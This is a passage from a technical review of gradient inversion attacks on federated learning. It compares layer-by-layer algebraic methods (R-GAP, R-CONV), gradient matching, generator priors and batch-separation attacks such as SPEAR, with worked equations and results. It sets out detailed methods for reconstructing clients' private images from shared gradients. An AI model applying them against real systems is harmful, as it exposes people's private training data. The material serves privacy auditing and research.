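There is no fair comparison for deep networks. Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable ImageNet photographs from a trained ResNet-152, but the quality varied widely between images. Their attack recovered much of two photographs of fish and almost nothing of one of a black swan, so their conclusion that deep networks are as vulnerable as shallow ones is too strong. The same attack also did poorly on Zhu and Blaschko's trained ResNet-101. Still, the layer-by-layer methods have produced nothing comparable at that depth.

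Training harms all the methods, but in different ways. When gradients shrink, both sides of $Kx=g$ shrink by the same factor, so the exact solution stays the same. DLG's squared distance becomes harder to minimise, because it is a million times smaller if all gradients are 1,000 times smaller. The cosine distance avoids this problem, yet Chen and Campbell still found its reconstructions unrecognisable on both trained networks, while R-GAP's were more recognisable. They trained those networks on only two classes, cars and birds, so this is weak evidence that R-GAP has an advantage on trained networks in general.

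Gradient matching is more practical at high resolution because it avoids the memory needed for a pseudo-inverse. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two older attacks, DLG and the cosine attack, on 256×256 photographs of faces and a small convolutional network. Both attacks ran, but neither was accurate, with an MSE of 0.048 for DLG and 0.020 for the cosine attack. Eltaras and colleagues did not include gradient matching in their tests on larger images.

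Guo and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why larger images are harder to recover by gradient matching. It bounds the total error by a term that vanishes with more iterations plus one proportional to

$$\sqrt{B\,C\,H\,W},$$

where $B$ is the number of images in the batch and $CHW$ the number of values in each. But the total error is a norm over all $BCHW$ values. The typical error per pixel is that norm divided by $\sqrt{BCHW}$, which cancels the growth. The bound therefore allows large images to be recovered just as accurately as small ones, unless the other constants change. The theorem also assumes that the objective is strongly convex, which rules out the local minima that make gradient matching difficult. Guo and colleagues do find worse results at higher resolution in their experiments, which are better evidence than the theorem.

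### Gradient matching in 2025 and 2026

Guo and colleagues call gradient matching the most practical kind of attack, because it needs neither a trained generator nor a dishonest server, but they find its results unsatisfactory. They also find that FedAvg by itself offers some resistance.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reaches a similar conclusion for current image classifiers and object detectors. The attacks it tested combined the cosine distance with a smoothness penalty and, where possible, a prior on the averages and variances inside the network. The observer knew the labels. The results depended heavily on the mode of batch normalisation, which uses the mean and variance of the current data in training mode and fixed values in inference mode.

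| Network and images | Setting | Recognisable result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with normalisation before each convolution, CIFAR-10 | Training mode | Yes |
| ResNet-18 with normalisation after each convolution, CIFAR-10 | Training mode | No |
| The same network | Inference mode | Yes |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | One image | Partly |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | Two images | No |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, ImageNet | One image | No |
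| YOLOv8-nano, an object detector | Training mode | No |
| YOLOv8-nano | Inference mode | Faintly |
| RetinaNet and DETR, object detectors | Either mode | No |

Whether a reconstruction is "recognisable" is partly a visual judgement. The paper also reports structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The successful ResNet-18 attack scored only 0.054, and the unsuccessful one 0.041. Each setting used a single target, and the ImageNet photograph was the one of five that Swin-T leaked most. The paper warns that small networks on low-resolution medical images resemble the designs it found vulnerable.

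Its most useful tool is a test of whether the gradient distance can guide the search towards the true image. At regular points along a straight line from random noise to that image, the test compares a step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length to see which reduces the gradient distance most. For the three detectors in training mode, the best random step did better in 88% to 97% of the comparisons.

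Numerical precision also affects whether the attack succeeds. For YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, the gradient distance changed by only about $10^{-10}$ along the whole line. The attack worked in 64-bit arithmetic but returned a uniform image in 32-bit arithmetic, so an auditor who used only 32-bit arithmetic would have declared the network safe.

The paper interprets the failures as a lack of usable information in the gradient. That is reasonable for gradient matching but too strong as a claim about every possible attack, because a failed search, even a repeated one, cannot rule out recovery by another method. In the one-weight example, a step from 3 towards the true input of $-1$ also increases the distance between the gradients, although the gradient determines the input exactly and simple algebra recovers it. Chen and Campbell's full-rank networks are another example, with real images.

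Stronger priors can also reduce the error. Meng and colleagues used a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, and adjusted the image at each step to reduce the gradient distance. On the 256×256 faces and the small convolutional network, their MSE was about 0.00008, some 250 times lower than the cosine attack's.

The attack uses a diffusion model trained on photographs of faces, and its error was 33 times larger on LSUN, a collection of scenes, than on faces. Meng and colleagues say that the attack needs no prior knowledge of the target data, but this difference suggests that a matching prior makes it much more accurate.

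The attacked network mattered even more. On the same faces, the MSE was 0.00013 for VGGNet16 but 0.095 for ResNet-18. These networks have 16 and 18 layers, so depth alone cannot explain the difference.

### Two meanings of "analytic"

Surveys often divide attacks into optimisation-based, generation-based and analytic ones. Guo and colleagues use "analytic" for attacks that recover the input in closed form with the help of a malicious server. They conclude that these attacks work well but are easy for clients to detect.

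That conclusion does not apply to R-GAP or R-CONV, which are analytic in the older sense. They work on an unaltered model, so the client has nothing to detect. The strong results of malicious servers also do not show what an honest-but-curious server can achieve. One common technique is for the malicious server to insert a wide fully connected layer, which avoids the difficulty of convolutions.

Some recent closed-form work does assume a passive observer. *Venom* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recovers the final layer's input by dividing weight gradients by bias gradients, then uses a trained network to turn those features into an image in one pass. It reports speeds up to 38,315 times those of earlier attacks. But the observer must first train that network on other images, and the method does not solve the equations of the convolutional layers.

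### Why small-network results do not carry over

The layer-by-layer experiments used plain stacks of convolutional and fully connected layers. Modern networks add pooling, skip connections and normalisation, and each changes the equations. For example, batch normalisation in training mode removes R-CONV's main advantage.

Without normalisation, a unit that ReLU has switched off has an output gradient of zero, so the observer never needs to know its negative value. Now suppose that the network normalises the convolution's output $z$ before ReLU. Write $\hat z_p$ for the normalised value at position $p$, $h_p$ for the gradient that ReLU passes back there, $s$ for the channel's standard deviation and $\gamma$ for its trained scale. The output gradient of the convolution is

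$$\delta_p=\frac{\gamma}{s}\left(h_p-\overline{h}-\hat z_p\,\overline{h\hat z}\right),$$

where the bars denote averages over the channel. For a unit that is off, $h_p$ is zero but $\delta_p$ generally is not, and it depends on $\hat z_p$, the value that ReLU has hidden. The observer can no longer write down the matrix $K$. In inference mode the two averages disappear from the formula, and the zeros return.

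With an invertible activation, the observer could still continue. Clients often share running averages of each channel's mean and variance, from which *Practical Feasibility* recovers the exact statistics of a client's data. With the usual setting, the new running mean is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current mean, so the current mean is ten times the new value minus nine times the old. An observer could use the same calculation to undo the normalisation in R-GAP, though any rounding error in the shared value would grow tenfold. The R-GAP and R-CONV experiments did not test this.

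The small-network results are most relevant to systems that still use small convolutional networks without normalisation. For anything larger, an auditor has to derive the equations for the actual architecture and mode of training to determine whether they can be solved, because neither a near-perfect recovery from LeNet nor a failed search on a modern classifier is enough to tell.

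## Adding optimisation or a learned model to the layer-by-layer method

R-GAP and gradient matching fail in different cases, so several papers combine them or replace the pseudo-inverse with a more flexible method. These changes can address a null space, bad conditioning or errors carried over from later layers. Most fix only one of these problems, and some make an accurate recovery worse.

### Choosing between two images

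Zhu and Blaschko proposed H-GAP, which runs both R-GAP and DLG and keeps the less noisy image. To measure noise without the original, the observer makes a smoothed copy of each image by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3×3 block around it, subtracts that copy from the image, and compares the size of what remains.

On CNN6 and CIFAR-10, the average MSE was 0.0069 for H-GAP, 0.010 for R-GAP and 0.050 for DLG. DLG must therefore have recovered some images better than R-GAP did, even though its average error was five times R-GAP's. On the rank-deficient CNN6-d, H-GAP's error equalled DLG's, as it would if H-GAP always chose DLG's image as the less noisy one.

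H-GAP does not correct any of the three errors. It only discards the image they damaged more, and its noise measure can miss damage. A uniform grey picture has no noise, and an image that is too dark by the same amount everywhere has the same noise as the original, except perhaps at the edges. The four-entry layer with the kernel $(1,-1)$ can produce this kind of uniform brightness error.

### Starting the search from R-GAP's image

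The observer can also start DLG from R-GAP's image. On LeNet with sigmoids, Zhu and Blaschko ran DLG this way for 8% of the usual iterations, and the MSE fell from $1.1\times10^{-4}$ to $1.1\times10^{-6}$. DLG from a random start reached a lower MSE, $3.7\times10^{-8}$, using the full number of iterations.

This repair mainly addresses inherited error, because a mistake in an intermediate layer no longer matters once DLG has an image to start from. A good starting image also helps with DLG's main weakness, its sensitivity to where the search begins. In the one-weight network from the previous section, a search from 3 moved away from the true input of $-1$, but any search from below about 1.28 reaches it, so even a rough algebraic estimate would be close enough.

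The search can't recover the part of the input in the first layer's null space or correct a wrong choice between an image and its twin, because the gradient is the same either way.

With leaky ReLU, the same procedure raised R-GAP's MSE from $1.5\times10^{-10}$ to $4.8\times10^{-4}$, which is still a hundredth of DLG's error from a random start. Zhu and Blaschko attribute this increase to DLG's instability. R-GAP's image was already accurate to about 0.00001 per pixel, so rounding error and the kinks in leaky ReLU probably affected DLG's steps more than the remaining mismatch did.

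A simple safeguard is to record the gradient distance of R-GAP's image before the search and keep that image unless the search lowers the distance. The paper does not report these distances, so it is unclear whether this would have prevented the damage. In a badly conditioned network, the gradient distance can fall while the image gets worse.

### Searching within each layer

At each layer, COPA searches for the preceding layer's pre-activation output, so it doesn't have to invert the activation. *Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification* compared COPA with R-GAP on two images and four versions of CNN3, using leaky ReLU. The table gives the MSE for each image.

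| Network | Rank-deficient layers | R-GAP | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | Second | 25, 31 | 0.055, 0.10 |
| Variant 2 | First and second | 12, 3.7 | 0.18, 0.26 |
| Variant 3 | None | 0.0000, 0.0000 | 0.036, 0.057 |
| Variant 4 | First | 0.048, 0.038 | 0.087, 0.11 |

R-GAP's error is enormous only when the second layer is rank-deficient. The pseudo-inverse then gives wrong values for that layer's input, and undoing the leaky ReLU greatly magnifies the negative ones. In Variant 4 the first layer is rank-deficient instead, so no later step magnifies the error. COPA avoids the enormous error but is less accurate than R-GAP on the other two networks, including the full-rank one, whose input R-GAP recovers almost exactly.

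### Correcting each solution by gradient matching

In their 2022 paper, Chen and Campbell kept the pseudo-inverse and added a correction after it. When many inputs fit a layer's equations, their hybrid method looks for the one whose gradients best match the observed ones, instead of the smallest:

$$\min_x\; D\big(g_{\ge i}(x),\,g^*_{\ge i}\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad A_i x=r_i.$$

Here $g_{\ge i}(x)$ is the gradient of layer $i$ and all later layers when $x$ is the input of layer $i$, $g^*_{\ge i}$ is the observed gradient of the same layers, and $D$ is the cosine distance.

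Standard solvers for constrained problems did not always converge in a reasonable time. In the experiments, the method therefore minimises a weighted sum that allows small violations of the equations and penalises rough images:

$$\mu_1 D\big(g_{\ge i}(x),\,g^*_{\ge i}\big)+\mu_2\,\mathrm{TV}(x)+\mu_3\lVert A_i x-r_i\rVert^2.$$

At the first layer, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and $\mu_3$ is 0.05. The search runs for 10,000 iterations at the first layer, 8,000 at the second and 1,000 at each later convolutional layer. A network with three convolutional layers takes 19,000 iterations in total, about four times as many as the cosine attack used in the same tests. Iterations at later layers take less computation because they involve only part of the network.

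| Network | Rank-deficient layers | R-GAP's MSE | Hybrid's MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN2 Variant 1 | None | 0.0000 | 0.0008 |
| CNN2 Variant 2 | First | 0.0346 | 0.0051 |
| CNN3 Variant 1 | Second | 0.0531 | 0.0478 |
| CNN3 Variant 2 | First and second | 0.0518 | 0.0322 |
| CNN3 Variant 3 | None | 0.0000 | 0.0020 |
| CNN3 Variant 4 | First | 0.0429 | 0.0417 |
| CNN4 Variant 1 | Second and third | 0.0547 | 0.0610 |
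| CNN4 Variant 2 | Second | 0.0406 | 0.0139 |
| CNN4 Variant 1, trained | Second and third | 0.2174 | 0.3449 |
| CNN4 Variant 2, trained | Second | 0.0341 | 0.0288 |

The hybrid method had a lower error than R-GAP in six of the ten tests and a higher error in the other four. Each number is an average over two images, so the smaller differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

### What the gradient match can and cannot correct

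If $A_i$ and $r_i$ are exact, minimising the gradient distance in the constrained problem cannot identify the true input, a flaw that Chen and Campbell do not mention. Every solution of $A_i x=r_i$ then gives the same gradients from layer $i$ onward, and so the same gradient distance, just as every solution at a rank-deficient first layer gives the same gradient for the whole network.

The match can still correct inherited errors in $A_i$ and $r_i$. At the first layer it covers the whole network, so it also uses the virtual constraints that R-GAP ignores. This fits the results on the untrained CNN4 networks. The hybrid method reduced the error by two thirds in Variant 2, where the virtual constraints slightly exceed the second layer's deficit, but increased it by 12% in Variant 1, where they cover only part of the deficit.

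Among the rank-deficient networks, CNN2 Variant 2 shows the largest relative improvement, almost certainly because of the total variation penalty. The network's only convolutional layer is rank-deficient, and the fully connected layer after it can be solved almost exactly, so there is hardly any inherited error to correct.

A small example shows how the penalty can fill a null space. Take the kernel $(1,1)$, the input $(2,2,2,3)$ and the output gradient $(1,2,1)$. The output is $(4,4,5)$ and the kernel's gradient is $(8,9)$. All inputs of the form

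$$(2+s,\;2-s,\;2+s,\;3-s)$$

fit these equations. The pseudo-inverse chooses $s=0.25$ and returns $(2.25,\,1.75,\,2.25,\,2.75)$, which has a false ripple. Total variation is lowest at $s=0$, the true input. Chen and Campbell observed the same kind of improvement in their images, where the hybrid method reduced R-GAP's checkerboard pattern.

The penalty helps only if a wrong guess for the missing part of the image would make the image rougher. It cannot determine the brightness in the earlier example with the kernel $(1,-1)$, because changing the brightness leaves the differences between neighbours unchanged. CNN3 Variant 4, where the hybrid method barely helped, probably has a similar problem with colour. Its first layer has a single filter that mixes the three colour channels, and penalising roughness does little to separate them.

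Smoothing alone had similar effects in the COPA experiments with tanh, where *Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification* applied total variation to the finished reconstructions. On the rank-deficient CNN3 Variant 2, this lowered the MSE from 0.19 to about 0.07 for both images. On the full-rank Variant 3, it raised the MSE from 0.0001 to 0.0088 for one image and 0.0031 for the other.

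The weighted sum causes the harm to full-rank networks. The gradient distance and the squared residual are both minimal at the exact input, so a small change to the input barely increases either. If that change smooths the input, it lowers the total variation by much more than it raises the other two terms. The minimum of the sum therefore lies at a smoother image than the true one. With the hard constraint, a full-rank layer would have only one solution, so the correction could do no harm.

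A hard constraint causes trouble of its own when the layer inherits errors, because the equations may then contradict one another and have no exact solution. An observer can avoid this by starting from the pseudo-inverse's answer $\hat x$ and searching only over the null space:

$$x=\hat x+Nc,$$

where the columns of $N$ span the null space and $c$ is the unknown. For the third layer of CNN4 Variant 1, this reduces the search from 980 unknowns to 386 and keeps everything that the equations do determine.

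Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, took constraints from the gradients of fully connected layers and added them to the cosine attack on batches of images, comparing hard and soft versions. Neither version was always better. On a three-layer fully connected network with batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images, the soft version of one constraint did better, scoring 0.206 on LPIPS against 0.307 for the hard version (LPIPS measures visual difference, so lower is better). On VGG-16, with known labels and batches of 128, the hard version of another constraint was better at recovering the features entering the first fully connected layer. The recovered features had a cosine similarity of 0.982 with the true ones, compared with 0.728 for the soft version.

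With a single image, their more restrictive constraint allows only one point, so no search is needed. The weights they use to reduce noise then give the same least-squares formula used to recover a fully connected layer's input from its weight and bias gradients.

### A generator inside the linear solve

A pre-trained image generator provides a stronger prior than smoothness. In an appendix, *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* puts one inside R-GAP. Write $G(c)$ for the image that the generator makes from a short code $c$, and $f_i(x)$ for the input that layer $i$ receives when the network processes image $x$. At a chosen layer, the observer replaces the pseudo-inverse with the search

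$$\min_c\;\lVert A_i\,f_i(G(c))-r_i\rVert.$$

This addresses the null space in two ways. First, the candidates come from realistic images and the earlier layers can produce each one, so they satisfy the virtual constraints. Second, the search has far fewer unknowns. The second layer of CNN4 Variant 1 has only 1,435 independent equations for 5,400 input entries, but that is more than enough for a code of 100 numbers, the length used by the small generator DCGAN.

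The paper tested the idea on a network with a rank-deficient second convolutional layer. Using the generator for one or two layers improved the recovery substantially. When it was used at every layer, the recovery failed, and the error grew much faster from layer to layer than with R-GAP alone. A generator can usually only approximate a given image, so at a layer that algebra can solve, the search replaces a nearly exact answer with a less accurate one, and the error carries over to the preceding layer. The paper therefore advises against using the generator where the equations already determine the input.

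In this test, the observer searched only over the code. The observer can also adjust the generator's weights to fit the gradient. In the paper's main experiments, which used ordinary gradient matching on batches of four images, doing so raised the average PSNR from 14.3 to 15.6 dB. The generator's limitations were therefore part of the problem, but 15.6 dB is still far from an exact recovery.

The generator also has to suit the private data. A search over the codes of a generator trained on CIFAR-10 failed completely when the private data were photographs of faces. An observer with no suitable images may still be able to train a generator from gradients, as in the paper's experiment with four rounds of reports from 200 clients.

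The paper proves that the recovered image approaches the true one as the generator's error shrinks, assuming that only one image minimises the gradient distance. This assumption fails when the first layer is rank-deficient, which is when a prior is needed most.

### Training a model to carry out the recursion

*Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) replaces more of the algebra with an attack model trained to turn gradients into images. The model's structure is based on the layer-by-layer recursion, which the exact form follows closely and the coarse form follows only in outline.

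The structure matters because a general model would have too many weights to learn from the available data. CNN3 Variant 4, for example, has 47,131 gradient entries and 3,072 image values, so a single linear map between them would need about 145 million weights. The paper's training set of 10,000 input-gradient pairs would supply only about 31 million pixel values for images of this size.

The method also replaces the pseudo-inverse, which is hard to use inside a trained model. A pseudo-inverse multiplies the data in each direction by $1/s$, where $s$ is the singular value for that direction. When $s$ is small, a tiny change in it causes a huge change in the result. When $s$ reaches zero, the multiplier drops from a very large number to zero. Gradient-based training works poorly with such jumps.

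A trained replacement can also reduce errors from bad conditioning. Suppose that the input's value in some direction varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 across images, and that the data contain noise with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The multiplier with the smallest average squared error is then

$$\frac{s}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

instead of $1/s$. With $s=0.001$ and $\tau=0.01$, the pseudo-inverse multiplies the noise by 1,000 and has a typical error of 10. The other multiplier is about 10 and has a typical error just below 1, slightly better than always guessing the average. When $s=1$, the two multipliers are almost the same.

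A linear model trained on enough examples to minimise squared error would learn this damping. An observer can also apply it without training, by solving $(A^\top A+\tau^2 I)\,x=A^\top r$ instead of the usual least-squares problem. R-GAP doesn't include this step, although it takes much less computation than a search to treat bad conditioning. Damping does not restore the part of the input in the null space, since the multiplier is zero there. A trained model can fill in that part with values typical of its training images, but those values may be wrong for the client's image.

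The attack in the paper obtains its 10,000 pairs by injecting data into one client, which a passive observer cannot do. An observer who knows the current weights can instead compute the gradients of public images, but still needs images similar to the private ones. The relation between gradients and images changes whenever the weights do, so a model trained for one round may be less accurate in the next.

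Gradient matching can also start from the trained model's output, just as DLG started from R-GAP's image. This adds a check against the client's actual gradient, but the check still cannot detect errors that lie in a null space of the first layer.

### Where to use optimisation

Both the hybrid method and the generator made results worse when applied to layers that algebra could already solve. An auditor should therefore compute the rank and smallest singular value of each layer's system and use the pseudo-inverse wherever the system has full rank and is well conditioned. If a system has full rank but some very small singular values, damping is the first thing to try.

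When a later layer is rank-deficient, the search should cover only the null space and use information from the earlier layers. In the padded example from the section on rank, the only unknown is the constant to add to every entry, and the residual of the preceding layer's weight equations shows when the search has found the right value.

If too many inputs remain possible for this to work, a generator can narrow them further. Once the observer has an image, adjusting it to match the gradients of the whole network can reduce errors carried over from the layer-by-layer recovery, provided the observer keeps the starting image in case the match gets worse.

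If the first layer is rank-deficient, the equations don't fully determine the image, and only a prior can supply the rest. The auditor should therefore report how much of the image the equations determine, separately from the finished reconstruction.

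## Gradients averaged over a batch of images

Every equation so far comes from a gradient computed on one image. Clients normally average the gradients of a batch before sending them, so the observer has the same number of gradient equations but several times as many unknowns.

### What averaging does to the equations

For a batch of $B$ images, the weight gradient of a convolutional layer is

$$g=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}K_b\,x_b,$$

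where $x_b$ is the layer's input for image $b$ and $K_b$ holds that image's output gradient.

In the four-entry layer, the input $(1,2,0,1)$ with $\delta=(1,0,1)$ gives the kernel gradient $(1,3)$. Suppose a second image has the input $(0,1,1,0)$ and $\delta'=(0,1,0)$, which give $(1,1)$. The client sends the average, $(1,2)$, and the gradient equations become

$$x_1+x_3+x_2'=2,\qquad x_2+x_4+x_3'=4,$$

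where the primes mark the second image. These are two equations in eight unknowns, and the observer can write them down only after finding each image's output gradient separately.

The weight equations do not mix, because $Wx_b=z_b$ holds for each image. But the observer needs a separate $z_b$ for each one.

Even an observer who knew every $z_b$ and every output gradient could have too few equations to recover the inputs. For two images, the second layer of the three-layer example has 6,144 unknowns and 1,536 weight equations, but the number of gradient equations stays at 3,600, leaving it about 1,000 equations short. Late layers can have many more equations than unknowns. With 512 filters of 3×3 and a 7×7 input, each channel has 4,608 gradient equations for 49 unknowns per image, enough by count for 94 images.

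### A mixture whose weights sum to one

On a batch, dividing row $j$ of a fully connected layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives

$$u_j=\frac{\sum_b \delta_{b,j}\,x_b}{\sum_b \delta_{b,j}}.$$

Bouros and Liavas point out that the weights in this mixture always sum to one. For example, if the inputs $(2,0)$ and $(6,4)$ have output gradients of 0.3 and 0.1 in some row, the client sends the average gradients $(0.6,0.2)$ for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $(3,1)$, which is 0.75 of the first input plus 0.25 of the second.

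The weights can also be negative. With output gradients of $-0.5$ and 0.1, the weights are 1.25 and $-0.25$, and the division gives $(1,-1)$. If the inputs came out of a ReLU, the observer can tell from the negative entry that the row is mixed. When the output gradients nearly cancel, the weights become extreme. For example, output gradients of $-0.5$ and 0.49 give weights of 50 and $-49$.

Zhu and Blaschko report that, for a batch, R-GAP also returns a linear combination of the training images, with weights that depend on each image's $\mu$. They show this on a three-layer fully connected network with batches of two and five handwritten digits. DLG recovered both images from the batch of two, but with five images it sometimes produced a mixture similar to R-GAP's.

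The result is stated for R-GAP in general, but it does not hold exactly for convolutional layers. In a fully connected layer, solving the gradient equations gives a weighted sum of the images' inputs, even if the observer uses the wrong output gradient. In a convolutional layer, an observer who uses a single matrix $\hat K$ gets a sum of terms $\hat K^{\dagger}K_b x_b$. The weights are now matrices instead of numbers, so each input is distorted differently.

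### One candidate for each class

R-CONV++ uses the labels to separate the images. An image's output gradient at the last layer, $p-y$, is largest in size at its own class. With many classes and few images, an image that is alone in its class can therefore dominate that class's row. Eltaras and colleagues therefore proceed as follows:

1. Divide each class's weight gradient by its bias gradient. This gives one candidate per class for the input of the last layer.
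2. Undo the activation and solve the weight equations of the convolutional layer before it.
3. Repeat step 2 until the candidate reaches the image.

The method never uses the gradient of a convolutional layer, because that gradient is still mixed.

Suppose an untrained network gives each of 100 classes a probability of 0.01, and a batch has eight images from eight different classes. In the row for an image's class, that image's output gradient is $-0.99$ and each of the other seven images contributes 0.01. The candidate from that row is 1.076 times the right input minus 0.076 times the average of the other seven. For 48 images from different classes, the two factors are 1.90 and 0.90.

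The rows of the 92 absent classes return the plain average of the batch, so Eltaras and colleagues' assumption that a single image dominates most classes' rows does not hold here. The observer can discard many of these useless candidates by the sign of the bias gradient, which can be negative only for a class present in the batch.

Absent classes can also help isolate the input of a single image. If every image gives an absent class the same probability as class $c$, the other images make the same contributions to both classes' weight gradients. Subtracting the absent class's weight gradient from that of class $c$ then leaves exactly $-x/B$, where $x$ is the input of the only image in class $c$. R-CONV++ does not include this step, but an auditor should not rely on batch averaging to protect images in an untrained network.

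Training can make the rows less pure. An image that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.999 contributes $-0.001$ to its own row. If the network gives the same class a probability of 0.01 for another image, that image contributes ten times as much in magnitude. The method therefore needs a network that gives the class almost no probability for the other images, but a probability not too close to 1 for the right one.

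Eltaras and colleagues tested the method with LeNet-ex on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The last column of the table gives the average number of images that would be alone in their class if the labels were random, $B\times0.99^{B-1}$.

| Batch size | Images recovered | Expected number alone in their class |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 15 | 13.8 |
| 32 | 24 | 23.4 |
| 48 | 32 | 29.9 |

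The two columns are so close that shared labels probably explain most of the failures. Two images of the same class contribute about equally to that class's row, so the division returns something close to their average. Eltaras and colleagues do not list the labels, and they count images as recovered without giving an error or a threshold.

By the same formula, only about three images in a random batch of 16 would be alone in their class on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The method also needs an invertible activation and enough weight equations at every convolutional layer. No layer's output can therefore be smaller than its input, which rules out most image classifiers.

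### What a mixed row does to the image

If the activation left its input unchanged, a slightly mixed candidate would still give the observer the right image, with a faint trace of the others. The mixing weights sum to one, so the weight equations would carry the same mixture back through every layer, even with biases.

Undoing the activation function can turn a slight mixing of images into a large error. In the batch of eight, suppose one entry of the last layer's input is 0.05 for the right image and averages 1 over the other seven. The candidate's value is then $1.076\times0.05-0.076\times1\approx-0.022$. Undoing a leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 turns this into $-2.2$, although the true value before activation is 0.05. With a sigmoid, a mixed value may have no inverse.

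The mixture introduces an error at the start of the recursion that is far larger than rounding error. If the error grows fivefold per layer, as assumed earlier, a starting error of 0.01 would be visible after one layer.

If a layer has more outputs than inputs, an observer can usually detect the problem, because a mixed candidate leaves a residual in the layer's weight equations. If the layer has as many outputs as inputs and full rank, the equations have an exact solution for any candidate, so no residual reveals the problem.

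### Separating images at a fully connected layer

Earlier papers had already shown analytical attacks on batches for fully connected layers with ReLU, although Eltaras and colleagues describe their work as the first such attack. *No More Guessing* notes that only the images that activate a unit contribute to its row of the weight gradient. If only one image activates a unit, that image's input can therefore be recovered by division.

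Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis*, based an attack on such units. It works on fully connected networks if each image is the only one to activate at least two units in the last hidden layer and at least one in each other hidden layer. They also proved that infinitely many batches share the same gradient if the first layer has fewer units than the batch has images and no unit there is activated by only one image. With eight images and seven units, they changed almost every image beyond recognition while the gradient stayed the same to within about $10^{-8}$.

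Units that are active for only one image quickly become rare as the batch grows. If each image activates a random half of the units, the chance that a given unit is active for exactly one of 20 images is about 1 in 52,000.

*SPEAR* (2024) instead looks for groups of units that are all inactive for the same image. Let the columns of $D$ be the images' output gradients, divided by $B$, and the columns of $X$ their inputs. The weight gradient is then $G=DX^\top$. Its rank normally equals the batch size, provided the layer has at least as many units and input entries as there are images. A standard factorisation gives $G=LR$, where $L$ has $B$ columns, and the true factors are

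$$D=LQ,\qquad X^\top=Q^{-1}R$$

for a single unknown $B\times B$ matrix $Q$. For 20 images, $Q$ has 400 entries, however large the images are.

The attack finds $Q$ one column at a time:

1. Draw $B-1$ rows of $L$ at random and find the direction $q$ that they all map to zero.
2. Compute $Lq$. If some image leaves all the drawn units inactive, $Lq$ is normally that image's output gradient up to scale, and about half its entries are zero. A wrong direction gives far fewer zeros.
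3. Once enough directions pass this test, use the bias gradient to find their scale.
4. Check that the recovered inputs activate the units for which $D$ is not zero and no others.

With 20 images, about one draw in 26,000 succeeds, and a graphics processor can make billions of draws. On fully connected networks, the attack recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 images up to numerical error, even for photographs of 720×720 pixels. It took less than three minutes per batch. But the number of draws needed roughly doubles with each additional image. In a network 200 units wide, the success rate fell from 99% at 20 images to 63% at 24.

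*SPEAR++* replaces the random draws with a search for directions that make the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $Lq$ small, which favours vectors with many zeros. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 batches it recovered almost exactly with its usual optimiser.

| Batch size | Units in the layer | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 41% |
| 150 | 1,000 | 0% |
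| 150 | 4,000 | 100% |
| 210 | 4,000 | 7% |

Another optimiser raised the last figure to 77%. The method also worked with FedAvg, recovering 92% of batches after 15 training passes over 150 images in groups of 30, though by a looser standard, a PSNR above 25 dB.

### The affine subspace method

Both SPEAR methods need the zeros that ReLU creates. Bouros and Liavas rely only on the mixture weights summing to one, so their method also works with other activations. In the two-image example, the mixtures $(3,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ lie on the line through the true inputs, $(2,0)$ and $(6,4)$. An observer with two different mixtures can draw that line but does not know where on it the inputs are. For $B$ images, the line becomes an affine subspace of $B-1$ dimensions, a flat surface that need not pass through zero. The weaker, linear version of the constraint uses a subspace of $B$ dimensions that passes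 through zero.

Gradient matching then has to locate the inputs within the subspace. Bouros and Liavas ran this search on only the fully connected part of VGG-16. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the recovered and true inputs of the first fully connected layer, over five batches of ImageNet photographs. The "hard" versions search only within the subspace. The Cocktail Party Attack, a 2023 method, does not use labels. It treats the rows as mixed signals and separates them statistically.

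| Batch size | Cocktail Party Attack | Hard affine, labels unknown | Hard affine, labels known | Hard linear, labels unknown | Hard linear, labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0.998 |
| 32 | 0.921 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.863 | 0.992 |
| 64 | 0.922 | 0.792 | 0.926 | 0.791 | 0.991 |
| 128 | 0.933 | 0.678 | 0.761 | 0.676 | 0.982 |
| 256 | 0.919 | 0.622 | 0.723 | 0.614 | 0.957 |

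Without labels, the new method beats the older attack only at the smallest batch size. With labels, its linear version beats the older attack at every size. The linear version also beats the affine version for batches of 32 or more images, even though the affine constraint is stricter and equally valid. Dividing by small bias gradients may hurt the affine version, or its search may get stuck more easily.

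Assuming too large a batch also helped. When the observer searched for 32 inputs in a batch of 16 without labels, the linear version's similarity rose from 0.922 to 0.999. But Bouros and Liavas scored only the best 16 of the 32, which they chose by comparing them with the true inputs. They argue that an observer can easily spot bad images, but bad feature vectors are harder to spot.

### From features back to images

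For a convolutional network, all these methods recover only the features that enter the first fully connected layer. The observer must then search for an image that produces those features. Pan and colleagues do this in a separate second stage, and Bouros and Liavas adopt the same approach.

*SPEAR* shows how much accuracy the second stage can lose. With VGG-16 and batches of 16 photographs, the recovered features had a cosine similarity of 0.984 with the true ones. The final images had an LPIPS score of 0.362, which is better than the 0.562 from gradient matching alone but far from exact. VGG-16 reduces the 150,528 values of a photograph to 25,088 features, so the features alone cannot determine the image, and the search also has to match the gradients.

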